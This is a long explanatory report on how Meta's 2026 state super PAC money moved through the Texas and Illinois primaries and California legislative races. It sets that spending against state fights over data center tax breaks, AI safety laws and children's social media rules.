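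In Illinois, the name Making Our Tomorrow gives no hint of Meta, and the committee described its purpose on its registration only as supporting candidates and communities. But the state requires fast reporting. A committee must disclose a contribution of $1,000 or more within five business days, or within two if the money arrives in the last 30 days before an election. During the final 60 days, it must also report independent expenditures of that size within two business days. A voter who knew where to look could find Meta's $750,000, Rice's name and the payments for each candidate weeks before the primary. It was harder to see which stations, printers or websites eventually received the money, because all of the payments went to one consulting firm.

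In California, a committee that gets at least 80 percent of its money from one company counts as sponsored and must put the sponsor in its name. This is why Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across (Meta) California includes "(Meta)". Its advertisements must also list its largest donors. During the 90 days before an election, it must report any independent expenditure of $1,000 or more within 24 hours. For the June 2 primary, that period began on March 4.

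None of these rules required Meta to explain why it chose a candidate or to announce where it would spend next. The umbrella committee could hold its $45 million for months and then send part of it to almost any state. By February 2026, a legislator in Ohio or Georgia could learn that the fund existed and how large it was, but would have had to wait for the first advertisements to find out whether any of the money was meant for a nearby race.

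## The Texas Republican primaries

Forge the Future Project, Meta's Republican committee, began its work in the Texas primaries of March 3, 2026. Eleven of the twelve candidates it supported won their nominations. The exception was Kelly Hancock, a candidate for state comptroller, who received far more of the committee's money than any of the others.

### What Meta had at stake in Texas

Meta has three AI data center projects in Texas. It built the first two in Fort Worth and Temple, and in October 2025 it announced a third in El Paso, initially priced at $1.5 billion. The El Paso campus could eventually draw one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

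Texas exempts qualifying data centers from its 6.25 percent sales tax on servers, other equipment and electricity. A company that buys $1 billion of servers therefore saves $62.5 million, nearly as much as Meta budgeted for all four super PACs. The state put the cost of the exemption at about $1 billion for fiscal 2025. Legislators also passed Senate Bill 6 in 2025, which makes new users of 75 megawatts or more, including data centers, pay more of the cost of joining the grid and lets the grid operator cut them off in an emergency.

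Meta had more reason to prevent a stricter AI law in Texas than to seek the repeal of the existing one. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 1, 2026, prohibits companies from developing or using AI with the intent to encourage suicide or crime, discriminate unlawfully or produce child sexual abuse material. An early draft resembled Colorado's 2024 act and would have required companies to assess the risks of AI used in decisions such as hiring and lending, but legislators dropped that requirement before passing the bill. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and he must give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing.

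The Legislature meets for only 140 days every two years, and its next session opens on January 12, 2027. In the spring of 2026, House Speaker Dustin Burrows and Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick, who presided over the Senate, both listed data centers among their priorities for that session, according to The Texas Tribune. Unless the governor called a special session, the House members elected in 2026 would be the only ones to vote on the subject until 2029.

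### The Hood County moratorium

One question for the session was whether a county may refuse a data center. Texas cities can zone land, but counties have little authority over how owners use their land, and many developers want large rural sites. Hood County, southwest of Fort Worth, had at least four projects under consideration in February 2026 and at least eight by May. Comanche Circle, which drew the most opposition, would cover 2,600 acres near Glen Rose.

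On February 10 the county commissioners considered pausing new projects for six months to study rules on air, water and pollution, the Fort Worth Star-Telegram reported. Residents were especially worried about their wells. Estimates of data centers' water needs are hard to check because Texas has no uniform way of tracking the industry's use. One Hood County developer later told The Texas Tribune (2026) that his three data centers would use less than 50,000 gallons of groundwater a day and that a number submitted to the local district board had been wrong.

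Eight hours into the meeting, the county attorney revealed a letter from Paul Bettencourt, a Houston Republican who chaired the state Senate's committee on local government. He and Representative Jared Patterson had written to Attorney General Ken Paxton, arguing that counties had no power to impose a moratorium. They asked Paxton to investigate any county that tried and to "explore any necessary legal actions," according to Texas Scorecard. The commissioners then rejected the moratorium, 3–2. The letter raised the risk of a lawsuit, but it may not have decided the vote, since some people at the meeting had already argued that the county lacked the authority.

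Two other state lawmakers sided with the residents, but another vote by the commissioners on a moratorium also failed. Supporters cited a section of the Local Government Code that they said gave Hood County the power, while opponents relied on the county attorney, the Texas Association of Counties and an outside law firm, Texas Scorecard reported. By early March the county had asked Paxton to clarify its authority, according to *North Texas county explores data center moratorium* (Lee, 2026). The county rejected the concept plan for one data center, saying the plan lacked information such as the source of the water, and developers later sued the county twice.

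Hill County, south of Fort Worth, went further in May and passed a pause of up to a year. Robert Paterson, a land use specialist at the University of Texas at Austin, told The Texas Tribune that the county was on "good grounds" because the pause had an end date and a stated purpose, though he said Texas had no good test case. A developer sued for $100 million, and two weeks after passing the pause, the commissioners unanimously withdrew it. They instead adopted a checklist for developers, which the county judge considered legally safer, the Tribune reported.

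Meta's three Texas campuses are in cities, so a moratorium in Hood or Hill County would not have stopped any of them. But the Legislature could settle the dispute statewide, either by giving counties the power to refuse data centers or by expressly denying it, and that would affect where Meta could build next.

### The candidates and the advertising

Forge the Future received $1.365 million from Meta in February 2026 and spent more than $1.2 million of it on the twelve candidates. Waltens, the senior editor of Texas Scorecard, reported the approximate amounts from the filings.

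| Candidate | Office sought | Meta-funded support | Position before the primary | Primary | November |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kelly Hancock | Comptroller | $495,000 | Acting comptroller, behind in polls | Lost | Not on ballot |
| Trent Ashby | Senate District 3 | $194,000 | House member, open seat | Won | Won |
| David Cook | Senate District 22 | $174,000 | House member, open seat | Won | Won |
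| Brett Ligon | Senate District 4 | $152,000 | District attorney, open seat | Won | Won |
| Cole Hefner | House District 5 | $38,000 | Incumbent | Won | Won |
| Cody Harris | House District 8 | $38,000 | Incumbent | Won | Won |
| Morgan Meyer | House District 108 | $29,000 | Incumbent | Won | Won |
| Helen Kerwin | House District 58 | $27,000–$30,000 | Incumbent | Won | Won |
| Pat Curry | House District 56 | $27,000–$30,000 | Incumbent | Won | Won |
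| Caroline Harris Davila | House District 52 | $23,000 | Incumbent | Won | Lost |
| Lacey Hull | House District 138 | $21,000 | Incumbent | Won | Lost |
| Janie Lopez | House District 37 | $9,000 | Incumbent | Won | Lost |

These amounts total about $1.23 million, roughly $130,000 less than the first-quarter spending ProPublica lists for the committee. The difference could be overhead or spending outside the period the state filing covered.

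Nearly all of the money went through FP1 Strategies, a political consulting firm in Virginia, which used it for digital advertisements, mail and phone calls to primary voters. The first digital advertisements supported Hancock, Ashby and Ligon. The advertising for Hancock praised his efforts to keep taxes low and improve education and did not mention AI or data centers, according to a Houston Chronicle story quoted in The Weaker Party's *Meta launches Texas campaign to get AI-friendly Republicans elected in March primary* (2026). Both subjects suited the race, because the comptroller collects the state's taxes and Hancock had been setting up Texas's new private school voucher program.

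Meta's reasons for considering these twelve people friendly to AI are less clear. Waltens noted that the company had not publicly detailed its legislative priorities in Texas, and neither he nor The Texas Tribune cited a statement on AI by any of the twelve in their accounts of the spending. Ten of them were members of the state House in April 2025, when it passed the AI law 146–3, so at least seven of the ten voted for it. Almost every other member did too, so the vote cannot explain why Meta chose these candidates over their colleagues.

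Their positions in the Legislature are a better clue. Meyer chaired the House committee that handles tax bills, including any change to the data center exemption. Cody Harris chaired the committee responsible for water and wrote the constitutional amendment voters approved in 2025 to set aside up to $1 billion a year for water projects. Hefner and Hull chaired the committees on public safety and human services, which have less to do with data centers. Ashby wrote the 2021 law that created the state's broadband office.

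The other choices are harder to explain. Kerwin is a former mayor of Glen Rose, near the Comanche Circle site, so she had reason to know how unpopular a data center could be. Cook ran for speaker in 2025 as the candidate of the party's more rebellious wing and lost to Burrows. Meta was also supporting Burrows's committee chairs, so it evidently was not taking sides between the two factions. Ligon had been a district attorney for 17 years and had no legislative record. Curry, Harris Davila and Lopez received small sums, perhaps because they were incumbents.

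### The comptroller's race

The comptroller decides whether a data center qualifies for the sales tax exemption and produces the revenue estimate that guides the state budget. The office cannot change the exemption, but its estimates could matter in 2027, because legislators will want to know what the exemption costs.

Governor Greg Abbott had appointed Hancock acting comptroller in 2025, but polls in the weeks before the primary showed Don Huffines, a wealthy former state senator, far ahead. Huffines mostly funded his own campaign and won a late endorsement from President Trump. Abbott spent heavily to support Hancock and provided about two-thirds of the $2.6 million Hancock's campaign spent in one two-week period, according to Click2Houston's *Former state Sen. Don Huffines wins GOP primary for Texas comptroller* (2026). The three leading candidates reported spending $16 million before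 the final week, and Meta's $495,000 equaled about 3 percent of that amount.

Huffines won 57.4 percent of the vote, enough to avoid a runoff. Hancock finished second with 23.7 percent, or 489,747 votes, and Christi Craddick, a member of the commission that regulates oil and gas, won 15.1 percent, according to Branch Politics' *Texas Comptroller of Public Accounts, Republican Primary*. Meta spent about a dollar per vote for Hancock.

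Given the polls, Hancock was a strange choice for a committee that otherwise supported likely winners. Meta may have backed him because he was Abbott's candidate. Abbott was running for another term and, if he won, could sign or veto any AI bill passed in 2027, so helping Hancock might have gained Meta some goodwill from Abbott even if Hancock lost. There is no direct evidence that Meta reasoned this way.

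State Senator Sarah Eckhardt, a Democrat, later won the office from Huffines, who had become comptroller by then (Serrano, 2026, *Sarah Eckhardt defeats Don Huffines to become Texas comptroller*). On the night of the primary, she had promised to work for Texans tired of, among other things, money wasted on "corporate tax breaks." Her statement did not single out data centers, but their exemption is one of the state's larger tax breaks for companies.

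### The legislative races

All three Senate candidates ran for open seats in Republican districts. Ashby, a House member since 2013, sought the seat of the retiring Robert Nichols and beat Rhonda Ward, a party activist, by 62.3 percent to 37.7 percent, according to Branch Politics' *Texas State Senator, District 3, Republican Primary*. Cook won 67.4 percent against two opponents, according to Branch Politics' *Texas State Senator, District 22, Republican Primary*. The incumbent there, Brian Birdwell, was leaving for a Pentagon post.

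Meta spent $1.68 per vote cast in Ashby's primary and $2.02 in Cook's, compared with 24 cents in the statewide comptroller's race. Ashby won by 28,000 votes and Cook by 37,000, so the advertising probably did not decide either race.

Ligon was the clearest favorite. He was running to succeed Brandon Creighton, who had left to lead the Texas Tech University System, and not for Mayes Middleton's seat, as the Houston Chronicle reported. He entered the race with endorsements from Creighton and Patrick, and Abbott also endorsed him, according to TX Roundtable, a site that follows Texas races. The Texas Tribune considered the district "all but certain" to stay Republican. Ligon beat his only primary opponent, Charlie Miller. On May 2 he won a special election for the last months of Creighton's term, with 75 percent of the vote against the Democrat Ron Angeletti. He beat Angeletti again in November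 for the full term. Republicans lost no Senate seats that month, and Ashby and Cook also won.

All eight House candidates were incumbents, and all won renomination. Only two of the more than 70 Republican House incumbents seeking another term lost their primaries, so Meta's candidates would very likely have won without its help. The runoffs on May 26 did not change the outcome for any of the twelve candidates.

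The general election was much harder for Republicans. Hefner, Harris, Kerwin and Curry ran in safe districts, which Trump had carried by 36 to 65 points in 2024. Meyer narrowly led or was tied in forecasts for his Dallas district and kept his seat. Harris Davila, Hull and Lopez lost to Democrats. Meta had given those three the least support of the twelve, and its February spending went toward primaries in which they were fairly safe. A Democrat also won the House seat that Cook had given up to run for the Senate.

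Eight of the twelve candidates won the offices they sought. The other four received about 45 percent of the money in the table, nearly all of which went to Hancock.

### The Legislature that meets in January

Democrats won at least 83 of the 150 House seats and took control of the chamber for the first time in more than two decades. Voters also replaced Abbott with Gina Hinojosa and Patrick with Vikki Goodwin, both Democrats, while Republicans kept the Senate. *Democrats flip Texas House amid generational wave* (Downey, 2026) reported that few people in either party had expected the House to change hands. Meta had chosen its Texas candidates eight months earlier, when Republicans controlled both chambers and the governor's office.

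Meta's three successful Senate candidates will still be in the majority. Goodwin will preside over the Senate, but Republican senators were expected to consider new rules limiting her powers, which have traditionally included choosing committee chairs. In the House, Meta's five remaining allies will be in the minority. The House decided in 2025 that only members of the majority party could chair its standing committees. If Democrats keep that rule, Meyer will no longer chair the tax committee, and Harris will no longer chair the one that handles water.

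## The Illinois Democratic primaries

Making Our Tomorrow, Meta's Democratic committee, did much worse in Illinois than its Republican counterpart had done in Texas two weeks earlier. In the primaries of March 17, 2026, it supported four Democrats running for the state House in and around Chicago. Paul Kendrick won his nomination, but Adam Braun, Aja Kearney and Jaime Andrade lost. Andrade had held his seat since 2013.

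### Taxes, data centers and children

Meta has a data center in DeKalb, west of Chicago. In June 2025 it agreed to buy the output of the Clinton nuclear plant in central Illinois, about 1.1 gigawatts, for twenty years starting in June 2027. The plant's owner, Constellation, had relied on a state subsidy that runs out in 2027, and Meta's payments will replace it.

On February 18, Governor JB Pritzker proposed a two-year pause in new tax credits for data centers, hoping to contain power bills, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pritzker to Halt Data Center Tax Perks as Power Bills Soar* (2026). The state's incentives saved 27 data centers more than $983 million from 2020 to 2024, an average of $36 million each. That total comes from a state report cited in the Illinois Environmental Council's *Gov. JB Pritzker suspends tax breaks for data centers, urges more discussion*.

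Pritzker also wanted to charge social media companies based on how many Illinois users they have. A bill to protect children on social media reached a Senate committee on February 25, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3977* (2026). In April, legislators heard testimony on a safety bill for developers of the largest AI models. None of these measures had passed by the primary, although Illinois had banned AI therapy the previous August.

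Making Our Tomorrow started spending on the day of Pritzker's speech. It had received Meta's $750,000 six days earlier, so the speech did not prompt the donation. Meta may still have expected the proposals, because Chicago had enacted its own tax on social media companies in 2025.

Several of the candidates Meta backed had publicly supported stricter rules for social media and data centers, according to the investing site Rallies' *Meta Pours $750K into Illinois Primaries Ahead of Social Media Tax Vote*. Few viable candidates in a Chicago Democratic primary may have opposed regulation. Meta may also have hoped the winners would listen to its views on the details of bills they were likely to support anyway.

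### The four races

*Unprecedented independent expenditures in state races* (Miller, 2026), a newspaper column based on state filings, reports that Making Our Tomorrow had spent $561,000 by March 13, including $230,000 for Kendrick and $172,000 for Braun. That leaves about $159,000 for Kearney and Andrade together. Earlier, when the committee had spent $340,000, Rallies listed $49,000 for Kearney and $43,000 for Andrade. The table divides the $159,000 in the same proportion, so its amounts for Kearney and Andrade are estimates.

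| Candidate | House district | Spending by Meta's committee | Spending by sports betting committee | Candidate's vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Kendrick | 12th, open | $230,000 | None | 47.5% | Won by 24 points |
| Adam Braun | 13th, open | $172,000 | $468,000 | 10.9% | Lost by 32 points |
| Aja Kearney | 34th, open | About $85,000 | $291,000 | 41% | Lost by 18 points |
| Jaime Andrade | 40th, incumbent | About $74,000 | $364,000 | 44.3% | Lost by 11 points |

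After the primary, IPM Newsroom's *Super PAC scorecard* put the committee's spending at about $750,000 and called the result a "dismal showing." But $750,000 is what Meta had given the committee for Illinois. The committee told the IRS that it spent $694,332 in the whole first quarter, so it probably spent between $561,000 and $694,000 on the four races.

Meta was one of several outside groups that together had spent $5.5 million on state races, including an open contest for comptroller, by March 13. Meta accounted for about a tenth of that total. Two years earlier, outside groups had spent a little over $500,000 on legislative primaries. According to Miller, Meta had pledged to keep its campaigning positive, and none of the committees he tracked had attacked an incumbent.

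Kendrick had worked in the Obama White House and on a Pritzker campaign, according to The Illinoize's *Legislative Primary Results*. Margaret Croke, who was giving up the seat to run for comptroller, endorsed him over three rivals. He received 8,719 votes, almost exactly twice as many as the runner-up, Litcy Ludvic Kurisinkal. Only 971 people voted in the district's Republican primary, so the Democratic nominee was very likely to win the seat.

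Meta spent $12.54 per vote cast in Kendrick's primary, more than seven times what it spent per vote in Trent Ashby's Texas Senate primary, but the advertising is unlikely to have decided the race. For Kendrick to lose without it, about 2,200 of his supporters, a quarter of them, would have had to vote for Kurisinkal instead. Kendrick also had the outgoing representative's endorsement, which may have mattered more in a four-way race between people who had never held the office.

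Braun finished fourth of five in the 13th District with 2,915 votes, and Meta's spending came to $59 per vote. Demi Palecek won with 42.7 percent, a result The Illinoize considered a bit of a surprise. Palecek, a National Guard member, had said she would refuse orders if the Guard deployed to Illinois.

Kearney lost in the 34th District to Cleopatra Cowley, who won 59 percent of the vote, according to Cozen O'Connor Public Strategies' *Illinois Insights Special Edition* (2026). The district runs from Chicago's South Side along the Indiana border toward Kankakee. Cowley became an advocate against gun violence after her daughter, Hadiya Pendleton, was shot and killed in 2013.

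Andrade's loss was probably the most embarrassing for Meta because he was already a member of the House. Miguel Alvelo-Rivera, a community organizer, beat him by about 1,600 votes. House Democrats had spent heavily to save Andrade, while the Chicago Teachers Union supported Alvelo-Rivera, according to The Illinoize's *Hammond, Andrade Lose Primaries*.

### Opponents and Meta's money

Palecek's campaign attacked Braun in a press release for benefiting from Making Our Tomorrow and called Mark Zuckerberg a "MAGA billionaire," according to The Chicagoland Journal's *Palecek Campaign Targets Braun Over Support from Gambling Interests and “MAGA billionaire”*. The campaign also criticized Braun's support from the sports betting company DraftKings and his work as a lobbyist. Palecek said she took no money from corporate PACs. Braun's campaign did not immediately respond.

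The attack shows how an opponent can use Meta's support against a candidate in a Democratic primary, but not how many votes it changed. Palecek was already distinctive because of her stand on the National Guard. Two other candidates also finished ahead of Braun without Meta's help. James O'Brien, who came second, won 27 percent even though the sports betting committee attacked him.

In the 40th District, Alvelo-Rivera favored public funding of elections so that candidates would answer to their communities and not to "wealthy donors." He also wanted the richest people and corporations to pay "their fair share" of taxes. That view is more consistent with the social media charge than with a tax break for data centers. Ballotpedia's *Miguel Alvelo Rivera* dates his answers to February 6, five days before Making Our Tomorrow registered in Illinois, so he was not responding to its spending. He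 wrote that his first bill would set up centers to connect workers with responsible employers.

Technology does not seem to have been central to the other winners' campaigns either. The Illinoize's short accounts of Kendrick, Palecek and Cowley cover their careers, the Guard and gun violence, but not AI or social media. Brian Gaines, a political scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, said after the primaries that people were wary of AI but "don't know what to think yet." He was discussing the AI and crypto industries' spending on races for Congress (Brown, 2026, *AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois’s Democratic primaries*).

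### The sports betting committee

A larger donor, American Future PAC, also supported all three of Meta's losing candidates. The PAC, which DraftKings and its competitor FanDuel fund, spent about $2.6 million on ten legislative races. The companies dislike Illinois's high taxes on betting and want to stop cities from adding their own. Miller wrote that Braun had been DraftKings' lobbyist at the statehouse.

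American Future spent $1.12 million on the Braun, Kearney and Andrade races, more than three times what Meta's committee spent on them. Some of that money paid for attacks on O'Brien and Alvelo-Rivera. Voters in these districts would therefore have seen more campaigning from the betting companies than from Meta. If the advertising backfired, the results do not show which committee was responsible.

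Common Ground Collective, a committee fronted by the Chicago billionaire Michael Sacks, also spent $346,000 supporting Andrade and opposing Alvelo-Rivera. It criticized Alvelo-Rivera for missing a couple of elections and for his comments about the Democratic Party. Together, Sacks's group and American Future spent $710,000 on the race, nearly ten times Meta's estimated share.

American Future won all seven races that Meta stayed out of and lost all three that Meta entered. That exact split would occur by chance only once in 120 times if the ten candidates had been equally likely to lose, but they were not. Four of the seven winners were incumbents, and Andrade faced a challenger with strong support from local progressive groups and the teachers' union. Braun and Kearney were running for open seats and lost by wide margins, which makes it hard to blame Meta's fairly small share of the spending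 for their defeats.

Corporate support did not always hurt a candidate with the left. American Future spent $308,000 to help Shantel Franklin win an open seat on Chicago's West Side. United Working Families, a progressive group, congratulated Franklin and Alvelo-Rivera in its *Statement on the 2026 Primary Election Results* (2026), which also condemned billionaires who "believe they can buy our elections outright."

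Kendrick was the only one of Meta's four candidates without American Future's support, and he won. His race doesn't isolate the effect of Meta's money either, because he had Croke's endorsement and faced a split opposition. A useful comparison would need similar candidates in similar districts, some with Meta's support and some without, and these four races don't provide that.

### What legislators passed after the primary

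The March winners were not due to take their seats until January 2027, so the outgoing House voted on that spring's bills. The primary spending could have influenced those votes only by making legislators fear future spending or hope for future help. Miller had suggested before the primary that legislators' dislike of primary opponents "could turn to fear" if a billionaire or special interest backed one.

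They taxed Meta despite that fear. The revenue bill passed the House 73–41 on May 31 and the Senate early the next morning. It needed 60 votes in the House, so it would have passed even with four fewer. Pritzker signed it on June 16 over the objections of technology companies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Illinois Governor Approves Taxes on Digital Ads, Social Media* (2026).

Platforms with at least a million users in Illinois will pay a monthly fee of $165,000 plus 50 cents per user, according to IPM Newsroom's *Session slog ends in $56B budget, new taxes on social media companies* (2026). Smaller platforms pay less, and those with fewer than 100,000 users pay nothing. A platform with five million users would owe roughly $30 million a year, about forty times what Meta gave Making Our Tomorrow for the Illinois races.

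The same bill contains a tax that could cost Meta much more. From January 2027, companies that earn more than $1 million a year from targeted advertising in Illinois will owe 10 percent of that revenue, according to PwC's *Illinois legislature passes budget bill with new digital taxes* (2026). If 1 percent of Meta's roughly $200 billion in annual revenue came from such advertising, the tax would be about $200 million a year. But Meta may never have to pay it. Legislators expected lawsuits and budgeted no revenue from the tax for the year ending in June 2027. Maryland has spent five years in court over a similar tax, and Chicago's social media tax is also in litigation.

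The children's bill passed both chambers unanimously. Pritzker signed it on July 31, and it takes effect in 2028 (Szalinski, 2026, *Pritzker signs law regulating how social media platforms interact with children*). Platforms may not use a minor's viewing history to choose what appears in the child's feed. They may still show posts from accounts the child follows, search results and private messages. They may not send minors notifications between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m. Fines run up to $2,500 per child for an unintentional violation and $7,500 for an intentional one.

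Meta did get something close to its app store proposal. Parents will enter a child's age when they set up a device, and platforms will get the age from the device's operating system, which gives Apple and Google part of the job of checking ages. Meta will still have to change its feeds, and TechNet, a technology industry group, opposed the final bill.

The AI safety bill passed the House 110–0 and the Senate 52–5, according to Governing (2026). It closely follows the laws of California and New York but also requires an annual independent audit. TechNet objected that auditors had no established national standards to apply. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, and that OpenAI told senators aligned state laws could set a national direction. Pritzker signed the bill on July 6, and it takes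 effect in 2028.

Technology companies did better on data centers. With help from labor unions, they defeated the two-year pause in tax incentives and the POWER Act, a bill that would have set strict water and energy standards for large data centers, the Miami Herald reported. Because unions helped, it is hard to attribute the outcome to campaign money.

The victory was also brief, because in early June Pritzker ordered his administration to stop processing new incentives, though those approved before July stayed in place. He planned to return to data centers' electricity costs in the legislature's November session, according to Bloomberg Government's *Illinois Joins Ohio in Ordering Pause on Data Center Tax Credits* (2026).

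## The California Legislature

Meta put far more money into politics in California, its home state, than into the primaries in Texas and Illinois. It put nearly $30 million into influencing California politics in 2025, according to *Big Tech spends big in California*, a summary by the nonprofit newsroom CalMatters. Most of that was the $20 million transfer to META California. The total exceeded the $26.29 million Meta spent on federal lobbying that year, although the committee could keep its $20 million for the 2026 elections.

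Technology companies spent more than $39 million on California politics in 2025, including donations to nonprofits and spending on lobbyists. Meta accounted for about three-quarters of the total, which put the industry level with oil and gas as the state's top political spender.

### Why California matters most

Meta is based in Menlo Park, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also have their headquarters in California. Legislators considered more than 50 bills to regulate AI in the two-year session that began in December 2024. Other states often copy California's laws, as Illinois did with its AI safety law in 2026, so if Meta stops or softens a bill in Sacramento, other states may also end up with weaker rules.

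California had already tried several times to regulate AI when Meta announced its committee. Engadget's *Meta is launching a California super PAC* (2025) mentions a 2024 law protecting actors' digital likenesses and a broader bill against "critical harm" from AI. That bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to test their largest models for catastrophic dangers and to be able to shut them down. Meta opposed the bill partly because it releases models that anyone can download and modify, and it cannot shut down other people's copies. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

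Its author, Senator Scott Wiener, returned with a lighter bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later. The law took effect in January 2026 and applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main requirements apply to developers of such models with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, describe their safety assessments when they release a model, and report serious incidents to the state's emergency services office. The law also protects employees who report dangers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

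An early version of SB 53 would have made developers "submit to third-party audits," according to Tech Oversight's *CA Updates, Big Tech's Big Ugly Handouts in Trump Budget Bill*, from the summer of 2025. Legislators dropped that requirement before they passed the bill, and Meta then called the law a positive step toward balanced regulation. Publishing a safety plan costs little for a company of Meta's size, but a later Legislature could add the audits back, as Illinois did in its version.

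SB 53 also set up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster that still needs money from the state budget. *Building a Tech Economy That Works for All Californians* (2026) presents the cluster as a way for state agencies, researchers and small businesses to use AI without depending on the large cloud companies.

Democrats hold more than two-thirds of the seats in both chambers, enough to raise taxes or override a veto without any Republican votes. Wolffe (2026) reported on election day, in *California's legislative races put tech-backed Democrats and Republican gains to the test*, that the November vote was not expected to change that. Republican allies are therefore much less useful to Meta in Sacramento than in Austin. An ordinary bill needs 41 votes in the 80-member Assembly no matter how many members are present, so an abstention has the same effect as a no vote. After the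 2024 election, Democrats held 60 Assembly seats, so opponents of an AI bill would have needed 20 Democrats to withhold their votes, even with every Republican on their side.

### What Meta lobbied for and against

Meta's clearest success was AB 1043, a children's safety law that Meta and Google supported and Newsom signed in October 2025. From 2027, parents will enter a child's age when they set up a device, and the operating system will pass the child's age range to apps, as under the later Illinois law. Meta's app store proposal also called for parents to approve each download, but the law does not require this.

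Newsom signed AB 56 that same month, over the opposition of technology trade groups. It requires social media platforms to warn minors about the risks to their mental health. The groups also opposed AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots, designed to act like friends or partners, if the chatbots could foreseeably encourage self-harm or sexual conversation. Newsom vetoed that bill, saying it might lead to a complete ban on such products for minors. He signed a milder one, SB 243, which requires companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind minors that they are talking to software.

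It is hard to tell how much of this opposition came from Meta. California's lobbying reports list the bills a company lobbied on but not which side it took, and a company can also work through a trade group. KQED's *How Google organized opposition to a California privacy proposal* describes how this worked for AB 566, a 2025 privacy bill that became law despite the opposition. Google reported spending nearly $700,000 to lobby state leaders on that bill and others. It took no public position on the bill but paid groups such as the California Chamber of Commerce.

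The industry had an early success on data centers. Senator Steve Padilla's SB 57 would originally have created a separate electricity rate for data centers, so that households would not pay for the power lines and plants those centers need. By the time it passed in 2025, it called only for a study of whether other customers were paying those costs. Newsom also vetoed a bill that would have made data centers report their water use.

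*Google and Meta spent big this election cycle* (Johnson and Kimelman, 2026) reports that half a dozen data center bills followed in 2026 and that technology companies lobbied to shape them. Meta has built its large data centers in other states, so these bills probably affected its costs less than the AI and children's bills did. But the same proposals could spread to states where it does build. Legislators had until August 31 to pass bills, and the two-year session then ended. Sponsors of failed bills have to start again in the Legislature that voters elected in November.

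### Three ways to spend money in Sacramento

Meta sought to influence the California Legislature through lobbying, direct donations, its own super PAC (META California), and a committee it funded jointly with Google. Johnson and Kimelman found that its spending on state lobbying reached a record in 2025. Meta's total for that year was nearly $30 million, including $20 million for META California. If the total also includes the $5 million Meta gave the joint committee, a little under $5 million is left for lobbyists and all other donations.

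Donations to nonprofits are the least visible part. A company may give any amount to a charity that a legislator favors. The legislator has to report the gift only if he or she asked for it and it totals at least $5,000 in a year.

Besides spending on candidates, META California gave $602,000 to the campaign for Proposition 1, a bond measure for veterans' and affordable housing, according to the Fair Political Practices Commission (FPPC, 2026), which enforces the state's campaign finance law. The law allows this, as Rick Hasen had pointed out. Meta may have wanted more homes near its offices, or goodwill from other supporters, such as the two carpenters' union committees that gave $1 million each. OpenAI and Anthropic also gave $500,000 each.

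After that gift and the $3 million refund to Meta, at most $16.4 million of the original $20 million remained for everything else, including candidates, consultants and any spending on the governor's race. The FPPC's lists do not show how much went to legislative races because they cover committees formed mainly to support or oppose one candidate or measure. META California can support many, so it appears on the lists as a donor to other committees. The California secretary of state publishes itemized reports of META California's own payments.

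The joint committee, California Leads, started with $5 million each from Meta and Google and is not part of the $65 million. *Voters rebuked Elon Musk, but not California billionaires' spending in down-ballot races* (Wolffe, 2026) reports that the committee spent $17 million on legislative races and was funded mostly by the two companies. If Meta gave only its first $5 million, it paid for about 29 percent of that spending.

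Sharing the committee also kept Meta's name out of its title, because neither Meta nor Google reached the 80 percent share that makes a donor a sponsor. A voter who received a mailer from California Leads would have had to read the list of top donors to learn that Meta was involved. This may not have been the purpose, but it was useful in Democratic districts, where opponents could use Zuckerberg's name in an attack, as Demi Palecek had done in Chicago.

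California Leads says it wants to counter labor unions, which spend heavily on Democratic primaries. Grow California, a similar committee funded mainly by the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen and the venture capitalist Tim Draper, states the same goal. This goal extends beyond AI policy, because unions want higher taxes on business and stricter labor laws as well as rules on AI at work. Companies may find legislators elected with less union help easier to deal with on all of these issues.

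### The June primary

Outside groups concentrated on competitive districts and on safe Democratic districts where a progressive faced a moderate, according to CalMatters' *Big Tech and Big Business are spending millions to block progressives* (2026). Because the top two primary candidates advance regardless of party, two Democrats can face each other again in November. Republican voters then have no candidate from their party, and many may prefer the more moderate Democrat.

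In the primary, California Leads spent more than $1.66 million supporting Andrae Gonzales, $1.25 million supporting Mark Pulido and $820,000 supporting David Penaloza, all local politicians running for the Assembly, according to *The Astroturf Network Goes Statewide* (Firstenberg, 2026). Firstenberg writes for the Phoenix Project, a group that opposes wealthy donors' influence in California politics. He says most of the money went into "candidate coffers," but state filings list the committee's support for Gonzales as an independent expenditure, which Gonzales could not control.

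Gonzales is a Bakersfield city councilman. By April 24, California Leads had spent $516,000 supporting him, almost as much as the $537,000 his campaign had raised, according to filings that CalMatters (2026) compiled. A committee sponsored by the Service Employees International Union (SEIU) had spent $197,000 opposing him. That committee and two others tied to the union had spent about $277,000 supporting another Democrat, Ana Palacio. This brought the union groups' total to about $474,000, close to what California Leads had spent by then. California Leads later roughly tripled its spending.

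The contest in Assembly District 67, in parts of Orange and Los Angeles counties, was much more expensive. Pulido, a Cerritos city councilman, ran against Ada Briceño, a labor leader and former hotel worker. Briceño had the support of the California Democratic Party, the Working Families Party and Senator Bernie Sanders, and her internal polls showed her well ahead of Pulido in April. Between April 9 and June 2, outside groups spent $9.2 million attacking Briceño and promoting Pulido, according to Wolffe. Most of it came from Airbnb, Meta, Google and Larsen. Two casinos spent $500,000 supporting Briceño.

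An Assembly district has about 494,000 residents, so the groups spent nearly $19 per resident. California Leads paid for about one-seventh of that spending. Firstenberg reports that Grow California spent more than $1 million on digital advertisements supporting Pulido and more than $1.4 million on advertisements against Briceño.

Pulido advanced to the November election. Briceño told Wolffe that Pulido got through "because of the $10 million that was spent against me." Her polling lead makes this plausible, but candidates usually release internal polls that favor them, and a lead in April can shrink for other reasons.

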